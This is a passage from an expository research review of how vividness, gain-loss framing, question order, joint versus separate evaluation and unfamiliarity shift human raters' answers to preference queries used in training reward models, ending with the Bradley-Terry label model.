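The definition of vividness is also a problem. Most researchers follow the psychologists Nisbett and Ross, who call information vivid if it is likely to hold our attention and excite the imagination. The communication scholar O'Keefe argues against defining a feature of a message by its effects. If a text counts as vivid only when it holds people's attention, then vivid texts hold attention by definition, and a study that finds this has found nothing new.

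### Early evidence against a general effect

Taylor and Thompson reviewed the laboratory experiments in 1982 and concluded that the vividness effect was "weak if existent at all". They attributed this partly to the variety of methods. They also suggested that vivid messages have an advantage when many things compete for people's attention, whereas people in a laboratory have nothing else to look at.

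Frey and Eagly tested this idea in 1993 by playing vivid and plain recordings to students. They told some students to pay attention to the message and let others attend to whatever they liked. The vivid recording persuaded the second group less than the plain one did, which is the opposite of what the idea predicts. A second experiment gave the same result. Frey and Eagly suggested that the images had distracted people from the arguments. Among students told to pay attention, vividness did not make the recording less persuasive. A paid rater reading a query is probably more like these students, at least until she gets tired.

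Collins and colleagues (1988) offered a reason why so many people believe in the effect anyway. In their experiments, people judged vivid messages more persuasive than plain ones, but the vivid messages did not change their attitudes any more. If that is right, a rater's own impression is a poor guide to whether lively wording affected her. The question raters are asked would then matter too, because asking which of two accounts makes the more convincing case invites them to reward vividness, while asking what the agent should do may not.

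Vividness might also affect judgment through memory, if people rely more on vivid points because they remember them better. Shedler and Manis (1986) found that vivid material affected both the arguments people could recall and the judgments they made. But their statistical model showed no link between the two, so better recall didn't explain the change in judgment. An earlier experiment by Reyes and colleagues had found that vividness affected judgment only after a delay. If the effect does depend on memory, it should be small for a rater who answers with the text still in front of her.

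### The average effect

Blondé and Girandola combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants, most of them students. On average, vivid messages changed attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations more than plain ones, and intentions by 0.39. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

These averages are probably too high. When Blondé and Girandola removed outliers, the effect on attitudes fell to 0.17 and the effect on intentions to 0.22. They describe their findings as unchanged, and both effects remain statistically significant, but each is little more than half its former size. They also left out experiments that reported a non-significant result without giving the averages behind it, which removes some of the evidence against an effect. Their plots of the results are lopsided, as one would expect if small studies with weak results went unpublished. They conclude that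 this bias is unlikely because a formal test for it narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.07 for attitudes and 0.09 for intentions), but that seems too confident with so few studies.

The results also varied widely, and Blondé and Girandola looked for *moderators*, features of an experiment that go with a larger or smaller effect. Vividness changed attitudes more when the topic was positive, such as a product for sale, than when it was negative, such as a disease. The effect was larger in experiments where people recalled more of the message, but this comparison used eight experiments for attitudes and only four for intentions. For intentions, testimonials had larger effects than other methods, and replacing abstract material with concrete material had smaller effects. We would expect this pattern if part of the apparent effect came from added content.

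O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) compare these results with meta-analyses of 29 other choices a writer makes in a persuasive message. They express each effect as a correlation, *r*, which is zero if the choice makes no difference. They also give a *prediction interval*, the range in which the result of a new, similar experiment should fall 95% of the time. The table shows vividness, some closely related choices and, for contrast, the amount of evidence in the message.

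| Choice | Average *r* | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| Intense rather than mild language | 0.02 | −0.20 to 0.23 |
| An identifiable victim | 0.05 | −0.17 to 0.27 |
| Pictures added to text | 0.06 | −0.24 to 0.34 |
| A story | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.24 |
| Vivid rather than plain | 0.15 | −0.17 to 0.44 |
| More rather than less evidence | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 |

Vividness has a larger average effect than most of the 30 choices, whose median effect is 0.10. Pictures and stories have much smaller effects than vividness, which is odd because experimenters often use them to make a message vivid. Part of the reason may be that every experiment in Blondé and Girandola's set had confirmed that readers found the vivid version more vivid, while experiments on pictures can include pictures that no reader finds vivid.

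The prediction interval is more useful than the average to someone writing a single query. Taken at face value, it implies that the vivid version would do worse than the plain one in about one new experiment in six. This is typical of persuasive writing, where the interval includes effects in both directions for 28 of the 30 choices. Looking at particular audiences or kinds of message didn't help much. Most intervals included zero even under the conditions with the most consistent results.

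### Whether the vivid part bears on the argument

Smith and Shaffer proposed that vividness helps a message when the images support its point and hurts when they lead away from it. In their first experiment, 45 students each read one of three texts about the dangers of smoking, drinking and overeating. One text was plain, one had relevant images, such as bone-crushing accidents, and one had irrelevant images, such as reactions slowed "to a snail's pace". Students recalled about 6.5 arguments from the text with relevant images, compared with 4.2 from each of the others.

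Their second experiment tested how vividness affects judgment. In it, 288 students read a text that used either strong or weak arguments to claim that airlines should not publicise every terrorist threat. One weak argument was that panicking passengers might be sick on the airport carpet. The relevant images included a spotty prankster making hoax calls. The irrelevant ones came from Frey and Eagly's recording, which had called the terrorists "foaming martyrs". Anyone who pictures such a person would probably want to hear about the threat. The table shows the students' average agreement with the text on a scale from 1 to 9.

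| | Plain | Irrelevant images | Relevant images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak arguments | 3.67 | 4.08 | 3.90 |
| Strong arguments | 5.75 | 5.27 | 6.49 |
| Difference | 2.08 | 1.19 | 2.59 |

Relevant images made strong arguments more persuasive but had little effect on weak ones, while irrelevant images made students less sensitive to the difference between the two. So vivid details may help a reader weigh an argument when they bear on the point, but may stop her from noticing that it is poor when they don't. The pattern was clearest among students who don't much enjoy thinking hard. Those who enjoy it distinguished strong from weak arguments whatever the wording, although the difference between the two groups was not quite statistically significant.

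Blondé and Girandola found no support for this proposal across 31 experiments. But their estimate was imprecise, so relevance could still increase the effect of vividness on attitudes by as much as the whole average effect. They also compared how persuasive messages were on average, while Smith and Shaffer's main finding is about how well readers tell good arguments from bad ones. The proposal therefore remains plausible, and one careful pair of experiments supports it.

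### Predicting the effect of one vivid detail

Suppose half of the raters choose deletion after reading a plain description of the unsecured folder. A writer then adds only the line about looking inside a woman's chest. If raters' inclinations towards deletion follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.17 standard deviations would raise the share to about 57%, and a shift of 0.31 would raise it to about 62%. These figures are rough because the experiments mostly concerned advertisements and health advice, and they measured attitudes and intentions rather than estimates of probability.

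The line bears directly on the harm and is easy to picture, so it is more likely to move raters toward deletion than away from it. The effect is uncertain for this particular query, because some raters may find the image distasteful or sense that the writer is trying to manipulate them. A vivid detail about the client's office would be even less likely to move raters toward deletion, because it is irrelevant to the decision and would most likely distract them. A much larger shift in either case would be a reason to check whether the new wording had added a claim.

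Checking the prediction on one query would take more raters than developers are likely to assign. O’Keefe and Hoeken calculate that an experiment needs 780 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *r* = 0.10, and the median experiment in their collection had 161. Even a large experiment on one pair of texts would provide little evidence about other pairs. O’Keefe and Hoeken compare this to studying the difference between men and women by measuring one man and one woman. They recommend testing many pairs of messages in the same experiment. For a developer, this would mean writing plain and vivid versions of many queries.

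## How does wording change how good or bad an outcome seems?

Wording can change which outcome people prefer even when the description gives them every probability. In the best-studied case, describing a choice by the number of deaths instead of the number of survivors moves roughly a quarter of people from a safe option to a gamble. Some of these shifts are reasonable, because readers can learn something from a writer's choice of words, but that reason doesn't hold when the writer wants a particular answer.

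### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 read about lives saved, and another of 155 read about deaths.

| Wording | Sure programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody (28%) |
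| Deaths | 400 people will die (22%) | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die (78%) |

In both versions, the sure programme leaves 200 people alive and the gamble is the same. Each programme saves 200 people on average, so either preference is reasonable. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have answered differently with the other wording.

Tversky and Kahneman explain this with *prospect theory*, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a *reference point*, the state they treat as neutral. A reader who sees "saved" tends to start from 600 deaths and count each survivor as a gain, while a reader who sees "die" tends to start from 600 living people and count each death as a loss. The theory also assumes that each further life saved or lost affects the judgment a little less than the one before. Saving 200 people therefore feels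 more than a third as good as saving 600, which favours the sure programme. Losing 400 feels more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600, which favours the gamble.

A formula that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992 makes this concrete. As Kühberger (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*, sets it out, a gain of *x* has the value *x*^0.88 and a loss of *x* has the value −2.25 × *x*^0.88. If we leave out the theory's adjustment of probabilities, the four options have these values:

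- **Lives saved:** the sure programme is worth 106 and the gamble 93.
- **Deaths:** the sure programme is worth −439 and the gamble −418.

The 2.25 stands for *loss aversion*, the tendency to mind a loss more than one would enjoy an equal gain. Kühberger cites a figure of about 1.96 from a meta-analysis of more than 600 estimates. In this calculation, the reversal comes from the shift in reference point and the curve in the value of lives. Loss aversion can't be responsible, because it multiplies both options in the "deaths" version by the same number and so doesn't affect which is better.

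Loss aversion matters when a single option brings both a gain and a loss, and it explains why people turn down a coin toss that would win or lose them the same sum. Deleting the records in the unsecured folder is such an option, because it protects the woman's privacy but may destroy her only copy. If the theory is right, raters should be more reluctant to delete when the query presents the scan as something she would lose than when it presents the scan as already lost and keeping it as a gain.

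Wording can also make a gamble look like a certainty. Tversky and Kahneman described a game with a 75% chance of ending at once with no prize. Players who got through would receive either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, but they had to choose between these before the game began. Of 85 people, 74% chose the "sure" $30. Another 81 people chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. These are the same overall odds and prizes as in the game, but only 42% chose the $30. One participant in ten played for real money.

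An unpublished study they cite found a similar effect with a vaccine that halved the risk of a disease. People liked the vaccine better when it was described as giving full protection against one of two equally common strains than when it was described as working in half of all cases. A safeguard that "blocks every deletion outside the client's site" may likewise sound better to a rater than one that "blocks half of all harmful actions", even if those deletions are exactly half of the harmful actions.

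### Risky choices, attributes and goals

Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998) argue in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* that studies of framing had conflicting results because researchers used the word for several different things. They distinguish three kinds. *Risky-choice framing* affects people's willingness to take a risk, as in the disease problem. *Attribute framing* affects how people evaluate one feature of a thing, such as the fat in minced beef. *Goal framing* affects how persuasive a message is by stressing either the benefits of doing something or the drawbacks of not doing it.

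The evidence is best for risky choices. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, gave the disease problem to 6,271 people in 36 samples. The effect was 0.60 standard deviations, about half the 1.13 found in the original experiment. It was statistically significant in 86% of the samples and never significant in the opposite direction. It hardly differed between countries or between laboratory and online studies. Kühberger reports almost the same figure from a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries. In a meta-analysis of over 40 studies that used similar problems, 63% of people chose the sure option when it was a gain and 41% when it was a loss, a gap of 22 percentage points compared with 50 in the original experiment.

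In an experiment by Linville and colleagues in the early 1990s, about nine in ten students rated a condom as effective when they read that it had a 95% success rate against the AIDS virus, but only four in ten did when they read that it had a 5% failure rate. This is an example of attribute framing. Prospect theory does little to explain it, because the students weren't choosing between a sure thing and a gamble. The usual explanation is that "success" brings good associations to mind and "failure" brings bad ones.

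Kühberger found only one meta-analysis of attribute framing, which covered 25 studies of food. The effect averaged 0.47 standard deviations overall, but it was 0.82 for attitudes and 0.05 for intentions. A label that records how good a behaviour seems is more like an attitude than an intention, so 0.82 may be the better guide. Kühberger also notes that the effect shrinks or disappears once people have tried the product, which a rater can't do with a hypothetical scenario.

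Goal framing can look just as powerful in a single experiment. Gächter and colleagues (2009) found that 93% of PhD students registered early for a conference when it described the difference in fees as a penalty for registering late, compared with 67% when it described the same difference as a discount for registering early. But the meta-analyses that Kühberger reviews put the average effect of goal framing on persuasion at only about 0.10, so the conference result is a poor guide to its usual effect.

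*Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, a meta-analysis of 146 experiments with 49,564 participants, gives the most relevant average for questions about what an agent *ought* to do. When each person saw only the positive or only the negative wording, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. There were signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished, and correcting for this lowers the estimate.

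Some wording effects are much larger and don't fit neatly into any of the three kinds. In a survey published in 1941, 62% of Americans said the United States should not *allow* speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should *forbid* them. When Klein and colleagues repeated the comparison, the effect was 1.96 standard deviations, over three times as large as in the disease problem. The two questions may not be equivalent, because someone can withhold permission without wanting a ban. Still, a developer who asks whether an agent should be "allowed" to delete the folder could easily get a different answer from one who asks whether to "forbid" it.

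Choosing raters carefully is unlikely to prevent these framing effects. Kühberger finds no consistent link between thinking style and susceptibility to framing, and being good with numbers makes little difference.

### Are the two descriptions equivalent?

The disease problem may not isolate the effect of wording, because readers could take its two versions to describe different outcomes. "200 people will be saved" doesn't say what happens to the other 400, so a reader could take it to mean that *at least* 200 will be saved. She could also take "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. If she reads the gamble literally, because its description is complete, the sure programme is better than the gamble in the first version and worse in the second. On that reading, most of the students chose sensibly. When Druckman (2001) described the sure outcome in full, saying that 200 people would be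 saved and 400 would die, the effect disappeared.

In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou (2024) tested this objection on 1,427 people. Each description gave only the good half of an option's outcomes, only the bad half, or both. With two options and two frames, this made 18 versions. The effect grew, vanished or reversed depending on the versions compared, which prospect theory doesn't predict. But a considerable effect remained across the whole balanced set, and even when both descriptions were complete, although only 97 people read those versions, and the sure option always came first.

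In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) repeated the experiment to address these weaknesses. The 1,697 participants were American adults recruited to match the census on sex, race, region and income. Each made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire, with the options in random order. He aimed for 480 people in the two conditions with complete descriptions, enough for an 84% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

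The framing effect persisted with complete descriptions: "400 people die" and "400 people are not saved" led to different choices even when readers also learned what happens to the other 200. This is good evidence that missing information explains only part of framing. However, the study was designed to detect an effect as small as 0.2, so the effect that remained may be far smaller than the usual 0.60, and complete descriptions may still be well worth writing. The sample also had too few people without higher education, and the choices were hypothetical.

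In another recent experiment, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, let 198 students open up to four cards with further facts before each choice. After opening no cards or one, students chose the safe option 19 percentage points more often in the gain scenarios than in the loss scenarios. After opening two or more, they showed no clear difference. As Chandramouli and Gernand acknowledge, this can't show that the extra information reduced framing. The students decided how many cards to open, and the gain scenarios always came first and covered different topics from the loss scenarios.

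Kühberger reports that about 60% of 380 framing papers from 1997 to 2007 studied *emphasis framing*, in which the descriptions draw attention to different aspects of an issue and aren't meant to be equivalent. For example, a writer might present help for the poor as a humanitarian act or as a cost to the government. As with added or omitted facts, a person who responds differently to the two descriptions hasn't contradicted herself. Descriptions of what an agent did will often differ in this way, since a writer can call the same deletion "protecting a patient" or "tampering with a stranger's files".

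### The order of cases

A rater usually answers many queries in a row, and the earlier ones can affect her later answers. Klein and colleagues asked people whether their country should let in North Korean reporters, and whether North Korea should let in reporters from their country. People who answered the question about their own country's reporters first were 0.30 standard deviations more willing to admit the North Koreans. That question presumably reminded them of fairness, so their later answer may be the better one, but it isn't the answer they would have given if asked only about the North Koreans.

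Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order in which moral cases were presented affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as those of other academics and people outside universities. In the runaway train case, for example, people tend to judge diverting the train more harshly when they have just considered a version in which a bystander stops it by pushing someone into its path. The order also changed which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

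In a second study (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case. This reduced neither the effect of order nor the effect of framing in a version of the disease problem. Philosophers who already knew about such effects, or who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand, were no less susceptible. Telling a rater to "think carefully" therefore seems unlikely to help much. Shuffling the queries would at least stop order from pushing every rater the same way. But a system that uses active query selection can't shuffle them freely, because it chooses each query based on earlier answers.

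### Judging options together or alone

People's preference between two options can reverse depending on whether they see the options together or separately. Hsee (1996) asked people what they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover.

| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
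| Seen together | $19 | $27 |
| Seen alone | $24 | $20 |

According to Hsee, this happens because some features are hard to evaluate without a comparison. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anybody can see that a torn cover is bad. The number of entries starts to matter when people can compare it with the other dictionary's. In a related experiment, people who saw only one gift thought a $45 scarf more generous than a $55 coat, because $45 is a lot for a scarf and $55 is little for a coat. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) found the same with thousands of participants.

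A rater who scores one agent's behaviour at a time may therefore give too much weight to a rude message and too little to the number of safety checks the agent ran. Comparing two agents would make the number of checks easier to evaluate. But Hsee and Zhang (2004) argue that side-by-side comparison can also mislead, because it draws attention to differences that people would hardly notice if they experienced only one option. If users will interact with only one of the agents, a separate rating may better reflect their experience.

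Seeing two decisions together doesn't help if people still judge them separately. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 students two decisions on the same page. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance to gain $1,000, and 84% took the sure gain. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance to lose $1,000, and 87% took the gamble. Together, the two popular choices give a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760. The other two give a 25% chance to win $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750, which is $10 better whether people win or lose. Only 3% of students chose that better pair, but all 86 people in another group chose it when the researchers had already combined the options for them. Labels for separate queries could go wrong in the same way, because each answer can look sensible even when together they produce a policy that is worse than an available alternative.

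### What a choice of words tells the reader

Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue that responding to framing can be reasonable. Two logically equivalent descriptions can give a listener different information, because speakers don't choose between them at random. They call this *information leakage*. In experiments by McKenzie and Nelson (2003), people were more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it had started full. Someone who hears "half empty" therefore has a reason to think the glass used to hold more, and listeners in the experiments made that inference.

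Suppose a rater has to judge whether an agent is reliable enough to work unsupervised. The writer of the query can tell her that the agent asked for permission in 70% of the cases where it should have, or that it failed to ask in 30%. She doesn't know what is normal, so she starts with a 50% chance that this agent is better than most. Suppose also that honest writers mention the successes 80% of the time when an agent is better than most and 40% of the time when it isn't, and otherwise mention the failures. By Bayes' rule, reading about the successes should raise her estimate to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or about 67%. Reading about the failures should lower it to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 25%. These figures are invented, but they show how a rational rater could answer the two versions differently.

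Now suppose that the writer wants the agent approved and would mention the successes whatever its record. The wording is then no evidence about the agent, and the rater's estimate should stay at 50%. If she thinks the writer is honest, she will still raise it to 67%. The writer exploits her habit of trusting a speaker's choice of words, which is reasonable in ordinary conversation. She could discount the wording if she knew about the writer's interest, but a query rarely includes information about who worded it or why. Even if she did know, that might not be enough, since knowing about framing did little to help the philosophers.

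The defence is also less useful to a developer than to the rater. Even when the writer is honest and the rater responds sensibly, her label partly reflects the writer's opinion of the agent. A developer who treats the label as an independent judgment will count that opinion twice.

A writer who wants a particular answer can now have an AI find the wording that favours it. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, had an AI system reword moral, medical and legal dilemmas to favour the option that another model had not chosen, while keeping the facts the same. Rewordings that appealed to particular values changed 36% to 47% of the decisions of three small language models, compared with 18% to 22% for paraphrases that favoured neither side. Some of the difference may come from altered content, since one example changes a post's "harmful ideology" to "a contested idea", which drops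 the claim of harm. People may also be less easily swayed than these models, which changed about a fifth of their decisions even after neutral paraphrases.

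## Are unfamiliar situations judged less steadily than familiar ones?

People's answers seem less steady when they have no experience of what they are judging, although few experiments have varied experience alone. An answer can be unsteady because it changes with how the situation is described or how the question is asked, or because it differs from what the person would do in the real situation. Experience steadies answers most when it brings feedback, as using or trading a product does, but expert knowledge often makes no difference.

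### Constructed and discovered preferences

Slovic argues in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often have no existing preference, so they form one when asked. Lichtenstein and Slovic, who edited a 2006 book with the same title, add that people use whatever cues are available, including misleading ones.

The main evidence is the *preference reversal*, in which people choose one option but put a higher price on the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic found it in a Las Vegas casino. One bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But of those who chose the first bet, 87% asked a higher selling price for the second. Slovic attributes this to the question about price, which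 draws attention to the amounts of money.

Preference reversals also happen with familiar things, since people in a casino presumably know something about betting. Slovic expects preferences to be most unstable when the task is complex and unfamiliar, such as putting a price on clean air. Irwin and colleagues (1993) asked people about better air quality and a better computer. People tended to choose the air but price the computer higher, and 41% reversed their preference. Gambles typically produce reversal rates of 40% to 50%. The comparison is loose because the rate depends on the options, but it gives no sign that preferences were less stable for the unfamiliar good.

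The economist Charles Plott argued instead, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), that people have stable preferences but need practice and incentives to discover them. Under this *discovered preference hypothesis*, people's early answers to an unfamiliar question contain errors, which shrink with experience. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, recounts Kahneman's objection that Plott used psychology only to explain mistakes. Kahneman compared this to studying vision only when it fails. People overestimate distances in fog because they treat blur as a sign of distance, but the same habit helps them judge distances correctly in clear air.

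Both views predict that beginners will give unsteady answers. If people discover their preferences, practice should lead them to an answer that was already theirs, but if they construct them, practice may lead them to a stable answer that depends on what they happened to see while practicing.

Tufano (2008), in *Are ‘True’ Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, tested this with a mixture of vinegar and Lucozade, a sweet soft drink. After tasting it, 200 students said how much money they would want for drinking another 60 ml. They made these bids six times, in groups of five or seven. In each round, the experimenters wrote the group's bids on a blackboard, and the middle bid became the price. Students who had asked for less drank the mixture and received that price.

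Tufano assigned students to groups at random, so if they were discovering their private tastes, the groups' average bids should have stayed similar. In the first round, group membership explained 17% of the variation in bids, close to the roughly 16% expected by chance. By the sixth round it explained 57%, as bids had become more alike within each group and the groups' averages had moved further apart. Raters who see one another's labels could also come to agree because they influence one another, and a developer might mistake their growing agreement for growing accuracy.

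Tufano also mentioned a price of 5p, 25p or £1.25 to each student before the first round, but this had no significant effect on their bids. By contrast, Burone and Leitner (2025) found that the first amount mentioned in an online survey had a sizeable effect on what people said they would pay for better health.

People can also settle on stable choices without having discovered what they like. In *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) gave 646 people a budget to spend on imaginary fruits over 10 or 20 rounds. Each fruit was worth a fixed amount of money, but participants saw only a rough guess of its value until they bought it. They changed their choices mostly in the early rounds, then settled before trying every fruit. Participants who overrated a fruit tended to buy it and learn its true value, while those who underrated it often never did, so beliefs became too pessimistic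 overall. Because the researchers assigned the values, the experiment cannot show that real preferences exist in advance. It does show that discovering a preference requires sampling the options, which a rater cannot do when the harm is hypothetical.

On some questions, people may have no underlying preference to discover. Kahneman told Sugden about informal observations of people who had seen both versions of a problem. Those who would not replace a lost theatre ticket often changed their minds after considering the loss of the same sum in cash, as if this brought them closer to what they wanted. But people who saw their conflicting answers to the disease problem were "dumbfounded", and neither answer felt more like their own. If that is typical, a developer can't find the correct label for such a case by asking the rater to reflect for longer.

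### Stated and actual payments

Economists face a similar problem when they ask what people would pay for a cleaner river, which people don't normally buy. *Hypothetical bias* is the gap between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the money is real. Researchers can measure it by asking people the same question with and without a real payment.

Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, collected 83 comparisons of stated and actual values from 28 studies. The median ratio of stated to actual value was 1.35, but some ratios were far higher. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which uses 462 observations from 87 studies, estimates that people overstate values by a factor of about two. The gap seems smaller for consumer goods. Schmidt and Bijmolt, in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*,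 found that people overstated by 21% on average across 77 studies, and by more for expensive products and speciality goods.

This is roughly the pattern we would expect if familiarity helped, although the meta-analyses also differ in their methods. *Task familiarity and contextual cues predict hypothetical bias in a meta-analysis* (2012) provides more direct support. Earlier models used only variables from economic theory and showed no consistent pattern in the bias. Adding task familiarity and contextual cues improved the models substantially.

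A rater who doubled every value would still rank two behaviours in the same order, so a uniform bias would do little harm to preference queries, but an uneven one can change the order. Suppose she would really pay £10 for an unfamiliar safeguard and £12 for a faster agent. If she doubles the safeguard's value and overstates the speed's by 21%, she will say £20 and about £14.50, and the label will record the wrong preference. These values are invented, but the two biases differ by no more than the meta-analyses' results do.

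### Showing the outcome instead of describing it

Some answers may be unsteady only because people can't make sense of the description. In an experiment by Hibbard and colleagues, people used satisfaction ratings to pick the best health insurance plan. With numbers alone, 45% picked an inferior plan, compared with 16% when the researchers added visual information. Unlike most studies of preference, this experiment had a right answer.

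Bateman, Day and colleagues (2009), in *Reducing gain–loss asymmetry*, tried something similar with a question that has no right answer. They asked 288 students about a stretch of Norfolk coast with 93 hectares of nature reserve. Each student made 16 choices between leaving the area as it was and changing the amounts of reserve and flooded land, at the cost of a higher water bill. One group saw the areas as numbers, a second saw a computer-generated flight over the landscape, and a third saw both. The researchers call the flights virtual reality, but they followed fixed paths and students watched them on an ordinary desktop computer.

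| | Numbers | Flight | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a hectare of reserve gained | £0.22 | £0.15 | £0.14 |
| Value of a hectare of reserve lost | £0.93 | £0.49 | £0.53 |
| Unexplained variation in choices | 1.94 | 1.46 | 1.20 |

The students who saw the flight chose more consistently, as the last row shows. The gap between the values of a lost and a gained hectare also fell, from 71p to 35p with the flight alone and 39p with both. Bateman and colleagues suggest that people rely on loss aversion when they can't picture what is at stake, and that the flight gave the students a better basis for their choices.

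However, the result looks weaker as a ratio. Students who saw only the numbers valued a lost hectare 4.2 times as highly as a gained one, compared with 3.4 times for those who saw only the flight and 3.7 times for those who saw both. The flight may therefore have lowered the value students placed on the reserve in general instead of making them treat gains and losses more alike. The estimates for gains are too imprecise to settle this. Since nobody paid a higher bill, we also can't tell which group's values were closer to what students would actually pay. The flight may have drawn attention to the scenery, because it showed what the marsh looks like but little about what lives there.

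### What people leave out when they imagine

The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed *construal-level theory*, which offers one reason why imagined cases mislead. It holds that people picture an event more abstractly the further away it is in time or space, the less it involves them, or the less likely it is. For example, people may think of moving house as a fresh start when the move is a year away, but think about packing boxes the day before. Distance should therefore lead people to give more weight to why they would do something and less to how they would do it. A rater considering the unsecured folder might settle on "protect the patient" without asking whether deleting one copy would achieve that.

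The evidence for the theory is disputed. Soderberg and colleagues (2015) combined 267 experiments and found a medium-sized effect of distance on how abstractly people think and on the judgments that follow. Maier and colleagues (2022) corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results and concluded that the literature substantially overestimates both the size of the effects and the evidence for them. The theory is therefore a weak basis for predicting how a particular query will go wrong.

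Another reason is the *focusing illusion*, in which people give too much weight to whatever they are thinking about. Schkade and Kahneman (1998) asked nearly 2,000 students in the American Midwest and southern California how satisfied they were with life, or how satisfied a similar student in one of the regions would be. Students in the two regions were equally satisfied, but both groups expected a Californian to be more satisfied. A question about life in California brings the weather to mind, but people who live there mostly think about other things.

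Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2000) found the same kind of error among college football fans, who overestimated how long a win or a loss would affect their happiness. Fans who first wrote down how they would spend a day after the game made more moderate predictions, which suggests that fans otherwise fail to consider the rest of their lives when predicting. But Levine and colleagues (2012) argue that part of the error in such studies comes from the questions. People asked how happy they will be after a defeat may describe how they will feel about the defeat, and researchers then compare that answer with how happy they are in general. Wilson and Gilbert replied that errors remain when the questions are clear.

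This mistake is easy to make with a written scenario, because the rater reads about only one problem. She may judge an open folder to be a disaster for the woman whose scan is in it, when that woman might only be annoyed for an afternoon. If the query is mostly about the client's instructions and mentions the scan in passing, the rater could instead underestimate the harm.

### The same dilemma on paper and in virtual reality

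People's answers to a written dilemma may not match what they do when they seem to be in it. Patil and colleagues (2014) gave the same people moral dilemmas as text and in a virtual environment on a desktop computer. Many who refused to sacrifice one person to save several in the text version made the sacrifice in the virtual one, although the size of the difference depended on which version came first. Francis and colleagues (2016) found a similar shift with a virtual version of the dilemma in which a bystander can save a group only by pushing someone to his death.

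These participants knew that nobody would die, and some may have treated the task as a game. The tasks also tend to differ, since people reading a text say whether an act is acceptable, while people in virtual reality have to act or do nothing before time runs out. So we can't tell from these studies how much of the shift comes from presentation.

Bostyn and colleagues (2018) came closer to a real decision. They told students that a machine was about to give a painful shock to five mice, and that pressing a button would redirect the shock to one mouse. (No mouse received a shock.) Of the students who faced the machine, 84% pressed the button, compared with 66% of those who only read about the situation and said what they would do. The students' answers to standard written dilemmas did not predict who would press it. The difference is in the same direction as in virtual reality, which is some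 evidence that written dilemmas understate people's willingness to do harm for a greater benefit. The same may not hold for an agent deleting files, where the person judging would not be the one acting.

### Which kinds of experience help

Direct experience of the outcome seems to steady judgments most. For example, attribute framing has less effect, or none, once people have tried a product. Trading can also help. *The Market* reports field experiments with more than 800 people in which market experience made preferences more consistent. But the improvement isn't reliable. According to Slovic, researchers eliminated preference reversals only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Sugden and his colleagues found that other violations of standard decision theory often persisted even after repeated practice for real money.

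Professional knowledge has a worse record of steadying judgment. Tversky and Kahneman report that in the lung cancer problem, the switch between survival and death figures affected experienced physicians no less than patients. Professional forecasters made conjunction errors, and philosophers were as susceptible as other people to the order in which moral cases were presented. The physicians' experience did not protect them, perhaps because physicians learn only slowly how their patients fare and never learn how the same patient would have done on the other treatment.

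*Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis* (Braga and Starmer, 2005) distinguishes learning how a procedure works from learning what one wants. A rater who answers thousands of queries gets plenty of practice with the procedure, so she may become faster and contradict herself less. But she gets almost no chance to learn whether she would stand by her answers, because nobody tells her what happened to the woman's records.

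## How does the wording of a preference query change what a model learns?

If a query's wording pushes most raters toward the same answer, a reward model can mistake the effect of the wording for part of what people value. Collecting more labels makes the mistaken estimate more precise but no more accurate. Wording also changes the most answers on close questions, and developers often learn the most from asking those.

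### A presentation effect in the label model

Most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Let *d* be the value that raters place on option A minus the value they place on option B. The probability that a rater chooses A is then

*s*(*d*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)).

The *logistic function*, *s*, turns any number into a probability. If the options are equally good, *d* is 0 and half of the raters choose A. If *d* is 3, about 95% do. Developers fit a reward model by finding the values that make the recorded labels most probable.

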